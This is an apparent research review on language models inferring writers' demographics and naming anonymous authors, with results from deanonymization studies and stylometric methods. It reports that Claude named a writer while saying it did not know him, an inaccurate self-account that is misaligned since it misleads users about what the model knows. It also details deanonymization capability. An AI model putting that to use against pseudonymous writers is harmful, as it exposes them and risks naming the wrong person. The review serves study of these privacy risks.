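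Small models are still much weaker than the best. In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) asked several open models to infer the gender and ethnicity of solo singers from more than 10,000 song lyrics, all in English or translated into it. They defined ethnicity by six world regions, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The largest model, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, did best, identifying gender correctly for 76% of songs and ethnicity for 44%. Accuracy was higher for longer lyrics, and for rap than for electronic dance music. The labels describe the singer, who may not have written the words, so the dataset may be responsible for some of the errors.

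### Defaults and stereotypes

When a text contains few clues, a model that has to answer will fall back on what it expects of people in general. Most of the models that Lafargue and colleagues tested treated North America as the default. These models correctly identified most of the North American singers but also labeled many others as North American. The models chose North America more often when they rated a song low on cultural references, which suggests that they named another region only when the lyrics pointed to it. With one prompt, Qwen 7B never answered Oceania or South America, although the dataset was balanced across the regions. The models' explanations for wrong answers often relied on a song's theme or emotional tone, and telling the models to ignore both improved accuracy slightly.

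In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions with no clues about the writer, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They asked the models to infer the writer's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a town or the country. They thought the models should say that the question gave no basis for an answer. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always guessed anyway, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The guesses were heavily skewed towards male, White, urban, well-off and highly educated writers. The models tended to infer a man from technical questions and a woman from questions about care or household planning.

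These questions have no real authors, so the experiment measures the models' willingness to guess, not their accuracy. When Panda and colleagues told the models to abstain without evidence, most guesses about gender and race disappeared, though the models had not changed. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability. The models' default guesses also matter for interpreting other results, because a model that calls nearly everyone educated will be right about most graduates without having detected anything.

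Models given more than text can take other shortcuts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* describes experiments that removed parts of a profile one at a time. They showed that the models relied on first and last names and profile pictures to infer gender and political orientation, which produced biased guesses for some accounts.

Relying on group patterns can be rational, but the errors fall on the people who least resemble their group. Suppose adults write 80% of the formal, cautious answers in a collection. A model that labels all of these answers "adult" based on their formality will be right 80% of the time, but wrong about every teenager who writes that way. High average accuracy can hide such errors, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5's guesses about race in the YouGov panel.

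GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities should have reflected this doubt, but often did not when it read the dating essays. The researchers scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and its true value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). It runs from 0 for perfect predictions to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong answer. On age, the model scored 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 from giving everyone the population averages, even though it picked the right age group more often. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often the model was right, the score improved to 0.31 with almost no change in accuracy, so the model had some information about age, but its original probabilities overstated how much.

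### The seventeen-year-old's answer

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) presents a test built around writers who do not fit their group. Three students at a US community college had answered the extra-credit question, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The first, a 17-year-old man, calls happiness a concept with numerous interpretations and ends, "I am unsure if I am happy." The second, a 28-year-old woman, says that happiness comes from within and lists a roof, a full belly, a car and a phone. The third, a 45-year-old man, wants to have no worries and to have season tickets to the Vegas Golden Knights, an ice hockey team.

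Lee gave all three answers to six models and asked them to match each answer to one of the three age and gender labels and give a confidence for each match. Random matching would get a third of the labels right. In another version, the models had to estimate the ages without seeing any labels. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17.

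| Model | Labels matched correctly | Mean confidence | 17-year-old matched correctly | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

The three weakest models usually attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old woman. They cited its emotional maturity among their reasons, so they seem to have taken a formal tone as a sign of age. Even the best models did far worse when they had to name an age themselves, which suggests that they solved the matching task partly by elimination.

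Small changes to the prompt also affected some models' accuracy. When Lee added that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Reminding GPT-5.6 Sol that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%. Neither change had a detectable effect on the three weakest models.

Confidence did not reliably indicate which matches were correct. Fable 5 was slightly more confident in its correct matches than in its incorrect ones, but Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were less confident in their correct matches. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident of the six models. After Lee revealed the true labels, it used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model.

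Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but they all used the same three texts. The repetition shows how consistently a model reads those texts, but gives almost no evidence of how it would read others. Fable 5's 94% means that it solved one puzzle in 33 of 36 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-4o was on that same puzzle. The texts also deliberately run against the usual pattern, so a model that correctly associates formal writing with adults would score worse on them than on ordinary texts. The confidence figures therefore can't establish that a model is overconfident in general, because it could be right in 88% of ordinary cases and still fail on these three texts every time.

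Lee states that this is a case study, not an estimate of how often models misjudge age. The study did not compare the models with human readers, who might well make the same mistake, and the signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them. The design can still show that such failures occur, since in July 2026 several leading models repeatedly mistook a teenager's formal writing for an adult's and reported high confidence.

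## Naming the author of a single text

A model needs general knowledge about hospitals and Scots to work out that a hospital worker in Edinburgh wrote the post about the night shift. To name the writer, it also needs information about that particular person. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7, a new model, had learned enough about her to name her from 125 words.

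### Piper's test

The words came from an unpublished draft about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television series. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both widely read bloggers. Piper had turned memory off and was using incognito mode. In case the software was still passing on her account details, she repeated the test through the developer interface and a friend ran it on his own computer, both with the same result.

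The draft was clearly the start of a political column, which limits the number of likely authors, so Piper also tried texts less like her published work. Opus 4.7 named her from a report on a pupil's schoolwork and from a film review, although she had never published a film review. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her. Both Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT named her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The essay describes a debating round, which Piper thinks may have helped.

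Other writers repeated the test on themselves. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet, yet Claude reliably named him from his writing while replying that it did not know who he was. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, and even faster from a eulogy for her mother. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the training data.

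Some attempts failed. For one of Piper's readers, the model kept naming Alexander and Yglesias instead of Piper. The reader then noticed that most of the wrong guesses were writers listed in the reader's own account settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. mtlynch, a user of the forum Hacker News, reported that Opus had suggested three technology writers with quite different styles, and suspected that it was relying on topic and favouring prolific authors. In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader reported worse results than Opus 4.7's on the same small set of samples.

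Opus 4.7 also failed to name friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. But when she gave it messages one of them had written in a chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper.

That mistake points to a weakness in the original test. Piper had written all of the texts, so a model that attributed every thoughtful essay to her would have passed. One reader suggested that the model favours her because she is known for asking models to guess authors. People whose replications succeed may also be more likely to publish them. A better test would use texts by many authors and count the wrong names as well as the right ones.

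### A test with 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026. They removed bylines and names, then gave each model one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest set of texts consisted of reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, a team member who had been a program chair of the conference, ran those experiments himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

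The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, any co-author counted.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (private) | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Reviews by six volunteers (private) | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
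| Journal reviews (recent) | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Computational linguistics papers (recent) | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories (recent) | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (recent) | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The ICML result is the strongest, because those reviews came from 3,342 people and had never been public. Its scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and Fable's score falls to 50.2% if names must match exactly. Weinberg (2026), writing for philosophers in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, cited the 56% score on the smaller private set, but that set has only six writers. Excluding the shorter meta-reviews, Opus 5.5 correctly identified the two most senior writers 66% of the time and the other four 23% of the time.

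The score for journal reviews is low partly because AI may have written many of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1–4% of those. Fable's accuracy was 39% on the rest, and 78% on reviews in the Nature family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent.

On Reddit, the most active users wrote more of the comments and were easier to name. Fable named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Its accuracy ranged from 79% in a C++ programming forum to 13% in one for anthropology questions. Fable scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, but Fable ran at a higher reasoning setting.

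Fable's overall score barely changed across five runs of the Reddit test, ranging from 29.9% to 31.1%. The model named the right user every time for 25% of the comments and a wrong one every time for 63%. The wrong name often changed from run to run, as one would expect if the model was guessing.

ICML publishes a list of its reviewers, so Desai and colleagues also measured how much a list of candidates helps. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable the 3,672 names raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list. Fable picked the right name for about 90% of the reviews whose author was on the list.

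### Writers the model already knows

The researchers gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. These ratings strongly predicted whether the model could identify the person's writing. Fable named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unfamiliar.

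Outside measures of exposure show the same pattern. Fable identified 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in the same forum in 12 months, 13% by those with 1 to 50 posts and comments there, and 69% by those with more than 500. It named who wrote 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings there. A few hundred comments under a pseudonym can therefore be enough for a model to recognize a writer who isn't famous.

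The model's own familiarity rating predicted identification better than these counts did. In a random pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher activity count about 78% of the time. For ICML reviewers, the number of papers and citations hardly predicted Fable's accuracy. The best outside measure, how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a public training corpus, had a correlation of only 0.31.

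The model probably learned about these people from their other writing during training. It cannot have memorised who wrote the ICML reviews, so it must have drawn on other text, presumably including the reviewers' papers. The evidence is correlational, though. Prolific writers may also have more distinctive styles, and the researchers could not inspect the models' training data or retrain a model without a particular person's work.

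Raising reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, helped most with authors who were slightly familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 Reddit comments. Between the lowest and highest settings, Fable's accuracy on accounts it rated a little familiar rose from 8% to 38%, though there were only 19 such accounts. Accuracy stayed close to 90% on very familiar accounts, and on unfamiliar ones it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. Some information about minor writers seems to be in the model already but takes more reasoning to retrieve.

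A low familiarity rating therefore does not guarantee anonymity. Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed only 6% of the Reddit comments by users it rated below 1.5, but there were so many that they made up 70 of its 126 correct answers. Similarly, Claude named Stevens while denying that it knew him.

The researchers also tested the reverse, giving Opus 5.5 only the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asking it to write two comments in the style of each. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written those comments. Among accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, it named the target at least once for 45%. It never named the target for accounts that met neither condition. This suggests that the model stores something about how particular people write, or at least what they write about. The result does not show that the imitations would fool a human reader, because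 the same model wrote and judged them.

Results were similar when the writers were AI models. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, whose output is probably the most common online, but for only 20% of texts from the other eight companies. It attributed nearly everything by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. US agencies had reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output, so Opus 5.5 may have correctly detected where the style came from even though its answer was wrong. Telling AI text from human text was easier. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

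### Style and subject matter

A model that knows a researcher's work might recognise their ideas, sources or prose. The plainest clue is a citation of the writer's own work. Fable did far better on journal reviews that contained one, but those reviews supplied only about a quarter of its correct answers, so such citations explain only part of its success.

Knowing who works on a topic explains more, at least for papers, as the earlier comparison of keywords, abstracts and full texts showed. For journal reviews, knowing the topic helped very little. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 28% of the time when it read the review, but 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review. Many people could review a given paper, so the identifying information must be mostly in the review itself, including the reviewer's opinions and expertise as well as their style.

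Paraphrasing helps to separate the effect of wording from that of content. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text to make its style less identifiable while keeping its meaning. For the six volunteers' private reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 fell from 41% to about 16%. Much of the evidence in those reviews was therefore probably in the wording, unless the rewriting also blurred some of the detail. The drop was smaller for papers (from 35% to 31%) and for Reddit (from 17% to 10%). Opus 5.5 could still usually identify very familiar writers. It named the writer of 32 of their 34 stories before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

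Longer texts contain more clues of every kind. Fable named the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Piper's 125-word sample was unusually short, since the Reddit comments all had at least 200 words.

The models' explanations may not show which clues they used. In one case, a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* had called themselves "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable named the right person and cited plausible clues, including this description, a specialist position on economic growth and happiness, and British spelling. Piper, however, found that the reasons Opus 4.7 gave for naming her were often nonsense, and thinks that models make them up afterwards. Desai and colleagues checked several thousand factual claims in four models' explanations against web searches, which supported 96% of them, but this doesn't show that the models used those facts to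 identify the person.

### Confidence and refusals

Fable's stated confidence separates its correct guesses from its wrong ones unusually well. On the recent public texts, when Fable stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 5.5, 53% for Gemini 4 Argon and 7% for DeepSeek. Fable was wrong with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek. At Fable's rate, a million texts would still produce about 3,000 confident misidentifications. These figures depend on how many of the texts come from writers the model knows, so they may not hold on a site where most people have published almost nothing.

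Fable and Opus 5.5 declined or were blocked on fewer than 2% of texts in the main experiments. The share without a name rises to 6–7% if replies that called the author anonymous are included. Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when run through Claude Code, compared with 14 when the researchers queried it directly. The most common reason in its refusals was the harm of naming the wrong person, and privacy was a much less common one.

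### Who gets misnamed

That harm may affect some groups more than others. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who had said or written 7,964 quotations. The quotations were split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and the researchers matched the groups on fame, measured by the number of Google results for each author's name. The best models were right about 25–27% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group, and least accurate for Black women.

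The models also differed in whether they mentioned an author at all. When Berman and colleagues asked only for the context of a quotation, GPT-5.1 left out the author for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. When the prompt included the right name, GPT-5.1 failed to give it in about 4% of cases for both groups. This suggests that most of GPT-5.1's gap comes from what it can recall unaided, though some other models still showed a clear gap even when given the name.

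Recalling a published quotation is a different task from recognising new writing, and Google results may not reflect how often an author's words appear in training data. Authors whom models overlook lose credit for their published work, but if the same pattern held for unsigned texts, they might find it easier to remain anonymous.

Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied who gets blamed when a system names the wrong author. They used Reddit users who had stated their gender, generation or native language, and a conventional classifier trained on features of writing style, which chose among 4, 8 or 16 candidates. When the true author was among the candidates, the classifier's error rate did not differ detectably between groups.

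The researchers then removed the true author from the candidates, so every answer was wrong. The classifier tended to choose someone who shared a trait with the real writer. It assigned women's comments to other women more often than to men, and with 16 candidates it favoured people of the same generation. The effect for non-native English speakers was stronger when they all shared a first language. A test that always includes the true author would not reveal this pattern, and in practice an investigator often cannot know whether the author is on the list.

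Some people may also attract more false matches than others, whatever group they belong to. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) proposes the standard that nobody should appear among the top candidates for other people's texts significantly more often than chance would predict. Neither Piper nor Desai and colleagues report such a test for language models, though it would help show whether Opus 4.7 names Piper too readily.

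Current models will usually fail to name an author who has little public writing. But a model that guesses anyway can only name people it has learned about, so a better-known writer with a similar style or interests may be blamed for the text. A wrong name could still reveal the author's circle of friends. When Piper tried more messages from her friend, Opus 4.7 named other mutual friends, and it mistook a second friend for yet another member of the group. She thinks people pick up habits of style from their subculture, which could explain why the wrong names came from the same group.

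## Comparing language models with stylometric baselines

Scholars were settling authorship disputes by counting common words decades before Claude named Kelsey Piper as an author. Counting takes little computation, and a classifier built on counts has no outside knowledge, such as facts about hospitals, Melbourne or Piper. If such a stylometric baseline does as well as a language model on the same texts, the model's score doesn't show that it found anything beyond word frequencies. On the evidence so far, models clearly outperform these baselines when they have little or no sample of a candidate's writing, but only barely when there is a short list of candidates with plenty of writing from each.

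### From function words to style embeddings

The best-known case is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) recounts the dispute over who wrote which essays. The day before his fatal duel in 1804, Hamilton gave his lawyer a list that claimed 63 of them. In 1818 Madison claimed 29, about twice as many as Hamilton had credited to him, which left 12 essays in dispute. Simple measures such as average sentence length could not distinguish the two men's writing.

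The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, who published their results in 1963 and a book on them in 1964, used function words such as "upon", "by" and "whilst". These words serve a grammatical purpose and, unlike a word such as "war", depend little on the subject. Hamilton used "upon" whatever he was writing about, while Madison rarely used it.

For each word, Mosteller and Wallace compared how probable its count in a disputed essay would be at each man's usual rate. Suppose, in round numbers, that "upon" appears 3 times per 1,000 words in Hamilton's writing and 0.2 times in Madison's, and that a disputed essay of 2,000 words does not contain it. At Hamilton's rate one would expect 6 uses, and at Madison's 0.4. If the uses are independent of each other, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶ for Hamilton and e⁻⁰·⁴ for Madison, so the missing word favours Madison by

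0.67 / 0.0025 ≈ 270 to 1

Writers use words in clusters, which makes the true ratio smaller, and Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this. They combined the evidence from 30 words and concluded that Madison wrote all 12 essays, though the evidence for two was somewhat weaker.

Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002, is a simple way to handle longer lists of candidates. It starts with the most frequent words in a collection, often a hundred or more. For each word, one takes its rate in a text, subtracts the average rate across the collection and divides by the standard deviation. The result is a z-score, which is 1.0 if the text uses the word one standard deviation more than average. Without this step, differences in "the" would swamp those in every rarer word. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the text and those of the author:

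Δ(text, author) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(text) − zᵢ(author)|

Suppose there are only three words. The disputed text has z-scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, author A has 0.8, −0.3 and 0.0, and author B has −0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. Then

Δ(text, A) = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.20

Δ(text, B) = (1.4 + 1.1 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 1.13

and the method chooses A. It would choose A even if neither of them had written the text, so an investigator also needs a cut-off beyond which the answer is "nobody on the list".

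Letter n-grams are runs of n characters, including spaces and punctuation. The three-letter runs in "cannae" are "can", "ann", "nna" and "nae". Counts of these runs capture spellings, word endings and habits such as double exclamation marks, without anyone having to list them in advance. A linear classifier learns from labelled samples how much weight to give each run for each candidate. To attribute a new text, it multiplies each count by the candidate's weight for that run, adds up the results and picks the candidate with the highest total. Political scientists also use word counts to place texts on a political scale, with the methods Wordscores and Wordfish.

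LUAR, from 2021, is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called a style embedding. Its developers trained it on texts with known authors, including Reddit comments, so that texts by the same person would get similar lists and texts by different people would get different ones. An investigator can then compare the lists for two texts by people who were not in the training data. This makes LUAR a much stronger baseline than Delta, but it can learn topics as well as style. If someone mostly posts about cycling, words about cycling help to match that person's comments. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, describe later attempts to prevent this. In one, developers trained on near-exact paraphrases that varied in 40 known features of style. In another, they contrasted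 people writing in the same conversation.

### What counting achieved

In 2006 Jonathan Schler and colleagues trained a classifier on tens of thousands of blogs, using both function words and words that reflect topic. It identified the blogger's sex about 80% of the time and age group (13–17, 23–27 or 33–47) about 76% of the time. Leaving out the ages between these groups made the age task easier. PAN, a yearly series of competitions in authorship analysis, later set similar tasks. One 2018 entry, which fed letter and word n-grams to a linear classifier, scored 82.2% on identifying the sex of Twitter users. Staab and colleagues compared this entry with GPT-4.

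Before large language models, stylometric classifiers could sometimes pick one writer out of a very large group, at least when the investigator already had labelled samples from everyone in it. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried to match a few posts from a blog to the rest of that blog among 100,000 others. Their classifiers ranked the right author first in over 20% of cases and in the top 20 in about 35%. When the classifiers could decline to guess, precision rose to over 80%, while recall fell by only half.

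### A fixed list of candidates

Direct comparisons with chatbots are recent. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025), a review of the field, found only three articles that used large language models for attribution.

In an early test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo blog posts and asked which of ten candidates had written each one. Their prompt listed features to consider, such as punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings. GPT-4 Turbo was right 87% of the time, compared with 20% for weighted word counts and 50% for BERT, a small language model released by Google in 2018. With 20 candidates, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63%, word counts 5% and BERT 33%.

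However, the ten-candidate test used only about 30 posts, and the baselines had no training on the candidates' other writing, which counting methods rely on. GPT-4 Turbo's lead also depended on the list of features in its prompt. Without the list, it scored 37%, below BERT. But *Sui Generis* (2024), which tested whether models could tell if two Latin texts shared an author, found that explicit linguistic and historical pointers generally made the answers worse for every model except Gemini.

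A fairer test gives both methods the same labelled samples. In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each candidate's known writing. They then attributed the disputed text to the candidate whose copy predicted it best, as measured by perplexity. They compared this method with those from an earlier benchmark, *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (2022).

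| Texts | Candidates | Texts per author | Average length in tokens | N-gram classifier | One GPT-2 per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 50 | 1,300 | 122 | 72.3% | 83.6% |
| Film reviews | 62 | 1,000 | 349 | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Newswire articles | 50 | 100 | 506 | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| *Guardian* articles | 13 | 34 | 1,052 | 100% | 94.5% |

The n-gram classifier beat GPT-2 on both sets of news articles. GPT-2 had a clear lead only on the blogs, where the posts were short but each author had written over a thousand of them. Averaged over the four sets, GPT-2 scored 88.1% and the n-gram classifier 87.0%, a small gain for a method that trains up to 62 neural networks. The GPT-2 method also shows which words favoured which candidate. In one blog post, "refuses", "painfully" and a capitalised "CARE" favoured the right author. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so a newer model might have a larger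 lead.

Word counts predicted who wrote essays in the *Federalist Papers* much more accurately than language models did. Jeong and Rockova took 65 essays known to be by Hamilton or Madison, left each out in turn and predicted its author from the others. One method reduced the counts of 145 words from Mosteller and Wallace's study to five recurring patterns, and its squared error was as low as 0.002. With averaged internal activations from BERT, GPT and Llama models, the error was between 0.12 and 0.18. Ignoring the text and always giving Madison a 14-in-65 chance, his share of the essays, would produce an error of about 0.17, so the worst of these language models did no better than that.

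Much of the winning method's advantage came from its choice of words. Plain counts of every word had an error of 0.113, hardly better than the best language model's 0.120. The winning method used words that Mosteller and Wallace had chosen partly by studying these same essays, which probably makes it look better than it is. Averaging also gives a distinctive word such as "whilst" no more weight than any other, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a model could find if it read an essay and answered a question. Asking a model directly would not have been a clean test either, because many history books give the answer. Even so, when Jeong and Rockova asked ChatGPT who wrote No. 52, it contradicted itself.

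Stylometric measurements can also improve a language model's judgement. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes SALA, a system that calculates figures such as average word length, punctuation count and the share of words that appear only once, then adds them to a prompt for GPT-4.1. The task was to tell one journalist's articles from other people's. With 10 sample articles, the figures raised the F1 score only from 0.654 to 0.674. With 500, they raised it from 0.681 to 0.827. GPT-4.1 alone gained very little from the extra samples, whereas averages over hundreds of articles describe a writer's habits much more reliably than averages over ten.

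The experiment did not include a classifier trained on the same figures without GPT-4.1, so it is unclear how much the model added. Some of the figures, such as the number of different words, also rise with the length of an article, so they may partly reflect a publication's usual article length rather than the journalist's style.

### Two short texts, or thousands of strangers

Authorship verification gives counting less to work with, because there may be only two short texts and no other writing by either author. Miralles-González and colleagues found a way to use a language model here without asking it for an opinion. First, a model rewrites both texts in a neutral style. A second model then receives the neutral and original versions of the first text as an example, followed by the neutral version of the second text. The researchers measure how probable this model makes the original second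 text:

score(t₂ | t₁) = log P(t₂ | N(t₂); t₁, N(t₁))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the texts, and N(t) is the neutral version of a text. If the same person wrote both texts, the example should make the second one easier to predict.

With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method averaged an F1 score of 74.9% across eleven verification tests, compared with 70.0% for the better version of LUAR and 70.2% for STAR, a similar system. Asking a Mistral model of that size whether the texts shared an author gave 57.3% with one published prompt and 30.1% with the feature list of Huang, Chen and Shu. A model's probabilities can therefore contain much more information about authorship than its answers show. To reach 74.9%, the method needed comparison texts from the same dataset, which an investigator may not have. Without them it scored 70.3%, about the same as LUAR and STAR.

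The method also worked for attributing fiction. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was right 71%, 70% and 89% of the time on three sets of stories, while STAR scored 57%, 63% and 76%. The method ran far more slowly than the style embeddings, which process each text only once.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tests a much larger search. For each text, a method ranked about 21,800 others in ten languages by similarity to find more writing by the same person. None of the methods was trained on these authors. The best model put a matching text in its top five in 25.8% of searches, compared with 19.7% for letter n-grams. The neural network's lead is real but modest, given that the n-gram method only compares strings of characters.

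The gap between language models and stylometric baselines varied widely with the type, language and length of the text. On blogs, the best model scored 23.2% and the best baseline 9.0%. On research papers, they scored 83.8% and 63.1%. In Arabic, letter n-grams scored highest, by less than a percentage point. On texts of ten tokens or fewer, the best model scored 18.7% and letter n-grams 15.7%, so very short texts remain hard for language models too, because they contain few clues.

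Models seemed to do much better on verification in the same benchmark. The lowest equal error rate was 7.6% for a Llama model, compared with 21.3% for the best baseline. But the test counted every pair of texts in the pool, and most pairs by different authors were presumably in different languages. A model can tell a Korean tweet from a German novel without recognising either author's style, so the 7.6% probably makes verification look easier than it is.

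A counting method cannot name an author without writing samples. Desai and colleagues showed that language models can, if they learned about the writer in training. SALA, which had to search for candidates instead, ranked the right journalist first for only 7.8% of articles, even with a prepared database of journalists and their work. Without the database, it identified none. In the account-linking tests of Lermen and colleagues, the classical baseline scored close to zero, but the language models could use facts as well as style.

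A tougher comparison would be to train an n-gram classifier on papers by the 3,672 people on the ICML reviewer list, then test it on the reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed. The classifier would have to recognise people across two kinds of writing, papers and reviews, which is usually harder than matching posts to the blog they came from. The result would show how much of Fable's 76% on that list could be achieved by counting n-grams.

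### Age, sex and the other attributes

Staab and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison for inferring an author's sex. On the PAN tweets, GPT-4 scored eight points higher than the n-gram classifier. Some of the tweets may have been in GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4's sample was large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

These results don't show that language models are better than stylometric baselines at inferring age. GPT-4 scored 78% on PersonalReddit and Schler's blog classifier scored 76%, but the tasks were very different. GPT-4 had to match readers' estimates to within five years, while the classifier read a whole blog and only had to pick the right age group. When a text has no explicit clues to age, such as a mention of a school year or a Moon landing, common words may contain most of the available evidence.

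Language models also have an advantage in inferring location and occupation, in this case because they don't need labelled examples of each clue. A classifier can link "hook turn" to Melbourne only if its training data includes people from Melbourne who used the phrase. It would need similar examples for every town and job, whereas GPT-4 needed none. A classifier could still compete if it only had to choose among a few cities and had thousands of labelled users from each, but no one could collect such data for every possible clue.

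### Separating style, content and memory

A language model that outperforms word counts may be using style, content or memory of the author. In the Edinburgh post, the short, clipped sentences are style. The mentions of NSTEMIs and Leith Walk are content, which becomes useful when combined with knowledge of the world. The model would be using memory of the author if it had read the same person's other posts and could connect them to a name. These categories can overlap even in a single word, as with "cannae", which is both style and a clue to place.

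One control is to compare texts about the same subject, so that the subject can't be used to tell which texts share an author. PAN's Reddit tests from 2023 and 2024 each have three versions, and the second and third control for topic. The table gives F1 scores from Miralles-González and colleagues for the better version of LUAR and for the method based on Mistral's probabilities.

| Test | LUAR | Mistral's probabilities |
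|---|---|---|
| 2023, topics not controlled | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| 2023, topics controlled | 73.7% | 69.8% |
| 2023, hardest version | 62.3% | 68.3% |
| 2024, topics not controlled | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| 2024, topics controlled | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| 2024, hardest version | 60.1% | 68.7% |

LUAR lost about 18 points from the first version to the last in both years, so topic was probably helping it a lot. Mistral lost 9 points in one year and 16 in the other. The neutral rewriting already supplies most of the content and leaves mainly the wording to predict, which may explain why Mistral did better on the hardest versions.

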